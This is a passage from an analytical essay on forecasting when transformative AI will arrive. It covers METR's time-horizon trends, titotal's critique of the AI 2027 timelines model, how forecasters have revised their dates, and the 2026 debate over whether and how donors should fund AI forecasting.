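| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019 | 7 hours |
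| 4.4 months (135 days) | Greenblatt's estimate for 2025 | 23 hours |
| 4 months | A faster recent trend | 32 hours |

The middle row comes from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August 2025. The seven-month trend would not have reached 27 hours until the end of 2027, so it was already more than a year too slow. METR has since introduced harder tasks, which makes the comparison imperfect but is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

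Greenblatt had earlier seen fairly good reasons to expect much faster progress, with a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The best model at that point had a horizon of a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, and said the data might not show any lasting change. Here, extrapolating the recent trend was more accurate than using the long-run average or expecting a sudden leap. That was hard to know in advance, because a few fast months can easily be noise.

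The choice of trend makes a big difference to plans. If the length of tasks AI can complete was an hour in March 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches a month (about 167 working hours) in the middle of 2029. Starting instead from 27 hours in November 2026, with METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it reaches a month by about September 2027.

### From a good trend to an arrival date

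Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not settle when AI can replace programmers, because someone also has to decide how long a time horizon is enough. In the model published with *AI 2027*, one forecaster thought an AI would need to complete tasks that take a person about six weeks, while Lifland thought ten years. Going from six weeks to ten years takes a little over six doublings. At four months per doubling, two people with these thresholds who agree about the trend would disagree by 25 months about the date.

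More data on time horizons won't settle this, because the data don't show how long a time horizon the Automated Coder requires. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his threshold from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimates that time horizons double every four months, so this change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months. By August the group doubted that any finite time horizon would mark the threshold, which is one reason it switched to extrapolating uplift.

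The further a milestone is from today's AI, the more of these judgements a forecast needs. Forecasters have to guess how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide, how soon automated coding would lead to automated research, and whether automated research would help AI master other fields. Tadepalli's main objection to an early date for superintelligence concerns the last of these guesses, and benchmark results from 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about it.

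A good short-term record may not show whose longer-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts predicted progress on AI benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters did. They also gave a 9% chance of AGI by 2030, compared with 1% from the superforecasters. But only five AI experts answered the AGI question, and a person might do well on benchmarks simply by being optimistic about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use questions that resolve by 2030 to test whether accuracy over a year or two predicts accuracy over five to eight, but the answer will come too late to help anyone prepare if AGI arrives before then.

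### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The model was meant to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended METR's trend in time horizons until they were long enough.

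The main dispute was over the shape of the trend. The forecasters gave about 40–45% weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They started from a time horizon of 15 minutes, at an 80% success rate, and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The total time for all the doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

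The curve fits an infinite number of doublings into less than four years, so it reaches an infinite time horizon by early 2029. The starting point has little effect on the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder, which was still mid-2026 when someone ran the model with AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal also found that the model fitted the past badly. Run backwards, it implied that AI progress had become 66% faster since 2022, whereas one of its own forecasters thought AI tools had sped progress up by 3–30%. A graph that the group shared with the public did not come from the model at all. In the more complex version, the write-up fitted a curve to AI's scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation ignored the curve and used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

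The deepest criticism, that there is too little data to determine which curve is right, would apply to almost any such model. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal found two simple curves that fit them about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, that put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

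The group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and later replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The group agreed that one could draw many different lines through the data. Fixing a bug titotal found pushed the model's forecast for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. That fix, along with corrections from another critic and from the group itself, moved the model's median, using Lifland's estimates, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

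However, the group defended the superexponential curve and said it should have given the idea more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must eventually curve upwards. The group also argued that very long tasks all depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project should need little extra skill for a two-thousand-year one.

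That is a reasonable argument that doublings get easier at some point, but it doesn't show that they were already getting easier in 2025, or that each took 10% less time than the last. METR's latest doubling time is somewhat shorter than Greenblatt's estimate for 2025, which is mild evidence for the group's view. But it is still far from what the model assumed, since a doubling time of 4.5 months that shrank by 10% with each doubling would have fallen to 2.7 months after five doublings.

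If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the original model's forecast will have been closer than the corrected model's, but that would not show the original model was better, because a bug produced much of the difference. One accurate forecast is weak evidence for the method behind it, especially when the forecaster has published several versions.

### Whether anyone should plan around such a model

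titotal objected most strongly to people making life decisions because of models like this, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI. The group answered that people can't avoid relying on some view of the date. Lifland's example was law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career. Someone who refuses to think about AGI and enrols is in effect betting that it is far away. In his view a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone.

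*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by another reader, praised titotal's technical work but rejected this conclusion. It argued that robust plans may not exist in AI governance, because what is politically possible in the next two to five years has little in common with what is possible over decades, and a compromise might do badly on either timeline. It also pointed out that most life changes people made in response to *AI 2027*, such as saving more or moving into AI safety, are reasonable precautions even if AGI takes much longer.

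The model's errors mattered only for some decisions. Suppose that in 2025 someone was considering a project that would finish at the end of 2027 and would be pointless if a superhuman coder arrived by then. If the project was twice as good as the immediate alternative, it was worth starting only if the probability of that was below 50%. They should therefore have turned it down at the model's original estimate of 55% and started it at the corrected 30%. If it was three times as good, they should have started it at either estimate.

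So titotal was right that nobody should have made a close decision because of this model. But Lifland is right that a person who had never considered an early arrival could learn something from it, since even the corrected version gave almost a one-in-three chance of arrival by the end of 2027. That person needed only good enough evidence that the chance wasn't close to zero, not an accurate model. Expert surveys and AI companies' statements offered some of the same evidence.

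### What repeated revisions show

The AI Futures Project has published how two of its members' median forecasts for AGI changed over time. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
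| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

In November 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast has therefore moved from early to later and back again, while Lifland's moved in one direction for four years and then reversed twice.

A forecaster who ignored the progress of 2026 would deserve less trust than one who revised their dates in response. But a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because anyone who expects to move to an earlier date next year should move now. Lifland's long shift from 2060 to 2031 suggests that he was reacting too slowly. He says he deliberately leaned towards later dates in 2021 because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards early ones.

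Revisions can also be too large. Suppose a forecaster first gives a probability *p* that AI will arrive by a fixed date. If the forecaster's probabilities are sound, the squares of all later changes, up to the moment when the answer is known, should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster who starts at 50%, drops to 20% and then rises to 60% has squared changes of 0.09 and 0.16. These already add up to the 0.25 expected for the whole period, and the last step to 0% or 100% will add at least 0.16 more. This could happen once by bad luck, but a forecaster who did it regularly would be overreacting to news. The AI Futures Project now publishes whole distributions about every quarter, so people will be able to test its forecasts this way after a few of the dates have passed.

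Until then, the reasons for each change to a forecast are more informative than its size. Lifland moved to later dates in July 2025 partly because of corrections to the model, so the April 2025 forecast had been less reliable than it looked. The move to earlier dates in April 2026 mostly followed new measurements, including a faster doubling time, although Kokotajlo's lower threshold was a judgement.

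The November revision is harder to assess. Lifland's August forecast implies a chance of roughly 18% that even the Automated Coder would arrive by the end of 2027. Three months later he thought the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive by then. A rise from 18% to more than 50% requires evidence that is at least four or five times as likely to appear if the milestone will arrive by the end of 2027 as if it won't. METR's estimate could be evidence that strong if AI caused the speed-up. If Anthropic's researchers were faster mainly because they had more computing power, as Tadepalli suspects, the same figures could easily have appeared even if the milestone were years away.

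Lifland and colleagues also admit that they don't know why their model was so wrong about 2026. They kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which works if those runs matched for the right reasons. The predicted dates moved later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, so the result was sensitive to how they chose the runs.

A planner should not be much more confident because so many people changed their forecasts at once. Mowshowitz describes a wave of revisions in November, but most of them responded to the same METR report. If that report is wrong, those revisions will be wrong too. Kokotajlo has also said that he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast uplift is growing, so even within a small field the estimates are not fully independent.

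For a plan that takes several years, a whole distribution is a steadier guide than a median. Someone who planned only around Lifland's median in August would have had to start again after the November forecast, but taking his 18% seriously as well would have partly prepared them for it.

An unstable forecast also causes more trouble for people starting a project than for people partway through one. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that AI arrives and makes a three-year project useless, and that the project, if finished in time, would be worth three times as much as a quick alternative. At the start, the project has a 34% chance of being finished in time, so it is worth about as much as the alternative, and a slightly earlier forecast would make the alternative better. After two years of work, the chance of finishing in time is 70%, so continuing is worth about twice as much as switching.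 Switching would then be better only if the yearly risk rose above 67%.

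## How timeline forecasting should be funded

In 2026, people in the effective altruism movement debated whether to keep funding forecasting. The debate began with a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, titled *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The writer, Marcus, had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold for about a year. He estimated that funders connected with the movement had spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and asked what decisions had improved as a result.

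He said other causes could show results. Animal welfare campaigners could point to hundreds of millions of hens living outside cages, and the Against Malaria Foundation to about 200,000 lives saved. He saw very little evidence that forecasts had led to demonstrably better decisions about anything that matters in itself. He thought people kept funding forecasting because it is an enjoyable game that feels like useful work. He also noticed that most of the money had gone to platforms and software, whereas a funder who badly needed an answer would pay a team of forecasters to find it.

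The $100 million is a rough total from one funder's spreadsheets. Marcus listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, as having received millions. He accepted a correction from one of its staff, who said that it had not and that clients paid for most of its work. His figure also leaves out unpaid time. He guessed that people in the movement had spent thousands of person-years on forecasting. If 2,000 of those years could have gone to other work worth $50,000 a year, the lost work would have been worth as much as all the grants. But much of that time was probably leisure that would not have gone to anything more useful.

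Another reader objected to the comparison with hens and malaria. Most money for forecasting comes from donors who want to reduce risks from AI and would not otherwise have spent it on mosquito nets. The fair comparison is with other work on AI risk, which also has few results that anyone can count.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute says it has changed

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, gave the fullest reply. He shared many of Marcus's concerns and said the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had for it. But he thought it had already informed some very important decisions, and gave these examples from his institute's work.

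| Who used the research | What is public |
|---|---|
| AI companies setting safeguards for more capable models | That the institute worked with them; the details are confidential |
| Senior US national security officials | The research that interested them, on how soon AI will match the best human forecasters |
| Coefficient Giving, when making grants | That it commissioned research from the institute |
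| Coefficient Giving, when it invited proposals for better AI benchmarks | A citation in the invitation, according to Rosenberg |
| The Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's science and technology department | That the institute gave presentations to them or is in contact with them |
| The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and RAND | Citations |
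| The *New York Times*, *The Economist* and Bloomberg | Citations |
| Ethan Mollick, Tyler Cowen, Will MacAskill, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange and 80,000 Hours | Citations |

In the RAND citation, Sarma and colleagues mention the release of the first results from the institute's expert panel, in a passage about how much happened in AI while they were writing. They don't use any of the results there. So a citation can show that a researcher knew about a forecast without showing that it affected their conclusions.

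The invitation for better benchmarks is a stronger example, because Rosenberg explains how the forecasts influenced it. In the institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. Both results are reasons to pay for new benchmarks, and Rosenberg says Coefficient Giving told the institute that the tournament had played a role in the invitation. There is separate evidence that the funder, then named Open Philanthropy, took the tournament seriously. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) announced a $75,000 award to the institute for the tournament and called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI.

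Here a forecast probably did inform a grant decision, but the forecast was about test scores over a few years. Most of the other examples are also about something other than the date of transformative AI, such as biological weapons or the economy.

On timelines themselves, Rosenberg noted that 80,000 Hours uses timeline forecasts in its career advice and that Dario Amodei's own forecast shapes much of what Anthropic does. In an earlier debate on the same forum, one reader guessed that work on AI timelines had moved more charitable money in recent years than any other research. That may well be true, but Marcus wanted to know whether decisions had improved, and people who change careers or move money because of a forecast can end up doing less good.

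The confidential examples are harder to use. Rosenberg says the institute has shown case studies to its funders, who can judge them. Everyone else has to rely on an organisation's own account of its success and on funders who have already backed it. An outside evaluator could help by agreeing to keep the details secret, asking each official or company what they would have done without the forecast, and publishing only a verdict. The evaluator should also ask whether the decision the forecast led to was good for the world. Marcus suspected that the Swift Centre's work for AI companies did more harm than good, because he weakly believes that almost any help to those companies speeds up dangerous development.

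### How much of the money is for AI timelines

The $100 million covers all kinds of forecasting, including platforms where people predict elections and wars. In May 2022 Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $5.5 million to develop its platform, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2026) lists the grant under forecasting. Open Philanthropy also paid the company Hypermind $121,124 for a tournament on AI hardware, benchmarks, research and economic effects, but classified that grant as work on AI risk, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*. The forecasting label can therefore mislead, because a total of only the grants that carry it would include election forecasting and leave out the AI tournament.

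| Funding | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus platform, 2022 | $5.5 million | All kinds of events |
| Forecasting Research Institute, December 2022 | $6.3 million over three years | Future research, much of it on AI |
| Hypermind tournament | $121,124 | AI progress |
| Open Philanthropy essay contest, 2023 | $225,000 | AI timelines and AI risk |
| Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, 2025 | $15.9 million | All kinds of forecasting |
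| The fund's last call for proposals | $8–10 million planned | AI that makes forecasts or improves reasoning |

The last row is especially easy to misread because Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* was mainly for AI that can forecast, and only incidentally for forecasts about AI. It offered typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. In February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, the funder announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned.

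The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Marcus welcomed the closure but expected Coefficient Giving to keep spending at least $5 million a year on forecasting. The change was more serious for small groups. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a notice about a group that builds forecasting tools, prompted a discussion of whether someone else could take over the group's work. A member of the group recalled there that two major funders had taken an interest in this kind of work and that both programmes "closed fairly quickly".

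Nobody in the dispute gave a total for AI timelines alone. One reader estimated that donors focused on AI and the long-term future give perhaps $10 million a year in forecasting grants, but reached that figure only by counting the AI Futures Project and METR. METR mostly measures what AI can already do, so spending on estimating dates must be considerably smaller.

Spending $10 million on timeline forecasts would use about 1% of the roughly $1 billion in AI grants that Coefficient Giving expected to direct for its main partner in 2026. The forecasts would justify that spending if they made the remaining grants just over 1% more effective. A smaller improvement would be enough if the $10 million would otherwise have funded grants that do less good than average. This is a good argument for spending something on forecasts, but it doesn't show that any particular forecast improves grants by even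 1%.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders have tried paying for arguments instead of funding organisations. The first was the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022, Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's basic assumptions about AI. Beckstead said that finding a serious mistake in them would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

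Beckstead published his own probabilities and stated how far an entry would have to move them to win $500,000. Larger changes would win more. He defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world as much as such AI would.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Prize if it fell to | Prize if it rose to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
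| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| Humanity loses control of AI and suffers an existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

Beckstead rewarded only large changes because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work. That was sensible, and it fits Cook's later estimate that correcting a confident mistake about timelines helps a funder far more than refining a reasonable estimate. The 2043 question was also well chosen. In July 2026, Toby Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, so he would put the probability of it arriving by 2043 above 50%. That exceeds the upper threshold if Ord's milestone is close enough to Beckstead's.

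But funders sometimes need other things more than a change in belief. One reader pointed out that raising the estimated cost of solving alignment tenfold would affect the fund's priorities as much as cutting its estimate of the risk from 15% to 1.5%, and would probably be easier to argue for, but no prize covered it. There was also no prize for showing that the fund was right about the danger but working on the wrong part of the problem, a possibility Beckstead himself had mentioned.

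FTX went bankrupt before the contest ended. Beckstead, who had resigned with the rest of the team, wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. The contest therefore could not influence the grants it was meant to improve.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor, partly to encourage people who had already started writing for the Future Fund. It received 135 entries and awarded $225,000 to six essays, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. One entrant noticed that five of the six winning essays were about risk. The only one about timing shared first prize. It argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and several readers thought that this was better evidence about investors than about AI.

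When a reader asked what the funder had learned, Schukraft said the winning entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He pointed out that the contest was for the best challenges to those views, so the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. Neither he nor the announcement mentioned any change in grants.

The contest may still have been worth running. A test that finds nothing can be worthwhile if it had a good enough chance of finding something important. If the contest had a 5% chance of making $100 million of grants 10% more effective, its expected value was $500,000, more than twice the prize money.

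### What the prizes cost besides money

The most important drawback of the Future Fund's 2022 contest may have been the time it took from entrants. One objection was that it could draw people away from solving problems, since someone could predict everything about AGI correctly and still do nothing to make it safer. Large forecasting prizes might tempt alignment researchers to write about dates instead of looking for solutions, and practice at forecasting would not necessarily make them better at alignment research. A reader who worked in the field similarly told Beckstead that people need more solutions whether AGI comes sooner or later, and that the contest wouldn't produce them.

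This can reverse the calculation for the second contest. Suppose each of the 135 entries took two weeks that could have gone to other work worth $2,000 a week. The entrants then gave up 270 weeks of other work, worth $540,000. With the prize money, the contest cost $765,000, which is more than the $500,000 it was worth. It would have been worthwhile if the chance of improving the grants had been 10% instead of 5%.

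The objection is weaker when the entrants are economists or professional forecasters who would not have done alignment research anyway, or when the funder is large and undecided. One reader replied in 2022 that if the Future Fund became convinced the risk was very high, it might spend almost all its money on AI, which could do more for alignment than a few extra weeks of research. But most alignment researchers can't redirect hundreds of millions of dollars with an essay, so a funder should avoid paying much more for forecasting than for the work it is supposed to guide.

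A funder can also waste the effort put into a contest by explaining the results poorly. Commenting on Schukraft's announcement, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers couldn't tell which arguments in the winning essays the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. He expected almost nobody to know what to do with the results. With little extra work, the judges could have published their probabilities before and after reading each winning essay, along with any grants they were reconsidering.

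Time may matter more than money in the next few years too. *Closing the LTFF*, an announcement about the Long-Term Future Fund, describes a field with many more AI safety funders than in 2017 and strong interest in how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. If that money arrives, forecasting grants will compete mainly for skilled people and grantmakers' attention. A cheap project that occupies three excellent researchers for a year could then take more away from other work than an expensive project that spends mostly on computing power.

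### What each view implies for grants

A funder's choice of project should depend on how it expects forecasts to reduce risk. The four views lead to quite different budgets.

| View | What to fund | Audience | Evidence of success | What the money competes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts inform decisions | Conditional forecasts and indicators tied to named choices | The people making those choices | Better choices than they would have made otherwise | Research on which projects work best |
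| Publication helps | Books, videos, exercises and briefings | Voters, officials and possible recruits | Changes in behaviour caused by the forecast | Advocacy and recruitment |
| The right actions barely depend on the date | Monitoring of AI's abilities and effects | Officials and safety teams with plans ready | Warnings early enough to use | Direct safety and policy work |
| Publication does harm | Private forecasts, or none | A few trusted planners | Better plans without a faster race | Open research and public debate |

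#### Paying for better decisions

On the first view, an applicant should name a planner, the options that planner is considering and the results that would change the choice. Coefficient Giving was already moving this way in its last call, when it wanted forecasts to guide action and looked for evidence that people making high-stakes decisions wanted the project. Its example of a forecast that gives most people little to act on was an election candidate's chance of winning rising from 45% to 60%. The election may be very important, but most people can't act differently because of the change.

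The funder can then set a maximum price. Suppose a foundation is about to spend $20 million on a five-year training scheme, and a study of AI timelines has a 15% chance of leading it to support existing researchers instead. If switching would do as much good as an extra $4 million, the study is worth up to $600,000. It is worth up to $80,000 if the chance of changing the decision is only 2%, and nothing if the foundation has already signed the contracts.

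Many forecasts fail this test because they leave out the planner's own actions. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who are given a 20% chance of some event learn little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how timelines would differ under different investments, strategies or diplomatic agreements. Rosenberg also considers forecasts that are conditional on policies the most helpful kind for decision-makers. For example, his institute might estimate how much each of several safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

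Prediction markets are poorly suited to forecasting AI timelines, especially over long periods. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2040 if AGI has arrived by then. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay only about 51 cents for it today, even if AGI is certain. Unless the platform pays interest, a price of 50 cents could reflect anything from doubt to near certainty. Markets also give traders a reason to keep their arguments secret. Funders can avoid both problems by paying experts and skilled forecasters to answer a planner's question and explain their answers.

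Small gains in a forecast's precision are rarely worth paying for. In the 2026 dispute, a forecaster who makes grants at the charity Founders Pledge said he knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 65% than to one of 63%. When he investigated a grant to set up a forecasting team at a security think tank, almost everyone he interviewed thought the forecasts mattered less than the habits needed to make them, such as asking precise questions and finding out where colleagues disagree. If they are right, a funder should judge such a team partly by whether the institution's staff argue better, which accuracy scores don't measure.

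Success would be easier to measure if planners wrote down what they intend to do before seeing a forecast and what they decide afterwards. Someone could then estimate how much better the second choice was. A better method is to give the forecast to only some planners, chosen at random. An economist who took part in the dispute is planning a trial of how forecasts affect decisions, though not specifically forecasts of AI timelines.

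Funders can also ask whether users will pay. The Swift Centre's clients do, which is reasonable evidence that they find its advice useful. But this test undervalues public forecasts. A student who chooses a better career after reading a free timeline doesn't pay the forecaster, and neither do the thousands of others who read it. Charitable funding makes the most sense for forecasts that help many people a little, or that help officials who aren't allowed to buy them.

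#### Paying for attention

If forecasts reduce risk through their publication, funding should shift from forecasters to communicators. A good video can increase a timelines model's audience, while a small improvement to the model hardly will. 80,000 Hours spent about $160,000 on its video about *AI 2027*. If a fellowship can bring one additional person into AI safety for $50,000, the video would have to bring in at least four people, or have some other effect worth as much, to do better.

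The same money could also support a campaign for a particular law. A forecast may reach people who would ignore a campaign, but a campaign tells people what to do. Funders can't compare the two by counting views, because one committee chair who holds a hearing matters more than a million people who remember the forecast and do nothing.

A group paid for both accuracy and attention has an incentive to publish dramatic early dates, because they usually attract more readers. A funder could reduce this incentive by giving forecasters a budget that doesn't depend on audience size and paying someone else to publicise the results. The forecasters should be able to correct the publicity, as the AI Futures Project did after newspapers misreported its dates.

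#### Paying for privacy

A funder worried about speeding up AI can ask forecasters to publish only part of their work. Beckstead asked entrants not to publish concrete proposals for how to build AGI, and let people submit dangerous arguments privately. A forecast of "probably before 2030" gives an AI company little help, but a detailed account of what today's models lack could help it decide what to build next. Forecasters could publish their probability distribution and general reasoning, and share the sensitive parts only with planners who need them.

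Coefficient Giving considered a similar danger in its last funding call, that better forecasting tools might help AI companies improve their models. It judged that the benefits probably outweighed this risk, partly because its grants were small compared with spending on AI and because it excluded work that encouraged deceptive abilities.

If a whole forecast is private, outsiders can't find its mistakes, as titotal was able to do with the *AI 2027* model, or judge whether the grant was worthwhile. Both problems are serious, and the second already arises with Rosenberg's confidential examples. Restricted circulation therefore makes most sense for a small amount of technical detail, or for advice to a planner about secret plans.

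### RAND's recommendations

If the best actions barely depend on when transformative AI arrives, funders might spend their forecasting money on preparation instead. Sarma and colleagues consider this objection. They favour plans that officials can adapt as AI develops, and argue that forecasting "serves the adaptive strategy itself".

| Recommendation | The work it calls for |
|---|---|
| Treat forecasts as scenarios, not exact dates | Planning |
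| Prepare contingency plans and decide what would trigger a review | Planning |
| Link forecasts to choices with conditional questions | Forecasting for decisions |
| Use a wider range of methods and disciplines | Forecasting research |
| Have independent teams test influential models | Forecasting research |
| Evaluate AI's abilities continuously and independently | Monitoring |
| Track several indicators often enough for short timelines | Monitoring |
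| Have AI companies measure how far AI automates their own research | Monitoring |

Only two of the eight items on the list are mainly about making better long-range forecasts. Three are about measuring what AI can do now, and none is about publicity. The list therefore supports critics of timeline forecasting more than it may seem to, since someone who never tries to guess the date of AGI could accept most of it.

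An adaptive plan still needs a forecast of how fast AI will improve while the plan's measures are being set up. Suppose a government needs a testing agency by the time AI can do month-long software tasks (about 167 hours of work), and the agency takes a year to set up. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, it will grow 3.3-fold during that year, so work on the agency should start when AI can do tasks of about 50 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR now finds, it will grow tenfold, and work should start at about 17 hours, a level public models have already passed.

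The government in this example needs a good measurement of what AI can do today and a forecast of how fast that will change over the next year. It can ignore arguments about whether AGI will arrive in 2035 or 2045. Short-range forecasts are also the ones people can check soonest. Sarma and colleagues are right that adaptation requires forecasting, but their argument mostly supports forecasts of this kind.

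Their advice about triggers is less consistent. In their summary they want concrete triggers, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Later they warn against treating indicators as "trip wires", because people will dispute what a threshold means when AI crosses it. The two positions can be compatible if crossing a threshold only requires officials to meet and decide what to do, without committing them to a response in advance. If METR's latest trend continues, AI will be able to complete two-week projects in about May 2027, so anyone who wants to use that trigger should decide soon who will attend the meeting.

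Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that most of their research programme won't matter on the shortest timelines, because transformative AI would arrive before the results. They still recommend all of it, because they think building unnecessary forecasting infrastructure would be a much smaller mistake than neglecting infrastructure that was needed. But they also warn that this kind of reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of spending on precautions, and that warning applies to their own programme. Funders should discount the value of a project whose results will arrive in 2030 by the chance that the important decisions come first. If that chance is 50%, the results would need to be twice as valuable, if they arrive in time, as those of a project that finishes next month.

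Their recommendation to expand independent evaluation is convincing, although RAND could gain from it, as one of the organisations they say already does some of this work and needs more money. Rosenberg could similarly gain from forecasting grants. Funders should discount both arguments a little and look at what the measurements have achieved.

### "AI measurement" as a funding area

During the dispute, a critic argued that the Forecasting Research Institute was really doing AI safety work and should have to compete with other AI safety projects for money. Rosenberg broadly agreed. He proposed treating "AI measurement" as a funding area of its own, alongside AI governance, technical safety research and efforts to recruit people into the field. This area would cover research on timelines, the size of particular risks and the likely effects of policies.

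Recent events support part of this proposal. When the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026, its main evidence was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. The revision didn't require a new forecasting platform or another survey of experts. METR's estimate could also be useful to people who reject the group's forecast, such as an official deciding how often to test new models. Funding work to check whether AI or extra computing power caused the acceleration would probably improve timeline forecasts more now than funding another way of combining opinions.

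A shared name could also hide important differences between projects. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon is useful on almost any timeline, while estimating whether AGI will arrive in 2040 or 2050 would change few current decisions. If one budget covers both, funders might scrutinize the second less because the first succeeded. This seems to have happened with "forecasting", a label that covered both platforms for predicting almost anything and studies of dangerous AI.

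A separate funding area for AI measurement would be most useful if it had specialist grantmakers, who can tell good measurements from bad ones, but no guaranteed share of the money. One commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* expected forecasting grants to improve after Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated fund, because they would have to meet the same standard as its other grants. AI measurement grants should meet that standard too. A grantmaker could ask each applicant which decision the measurement would inform, when the planner has to make it, and what else the same researchers could do.

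For a public indicator such as METR's time horizons, the applicant could describe two or three typical users and what they would do after a high or a low reading, since it would be unreasonable to demand the name of every user. The funder could contact some such users a year later. If none had acted differently because of the indicator, and none could describe a reading that would have led them to, the funder should stop paying for it.
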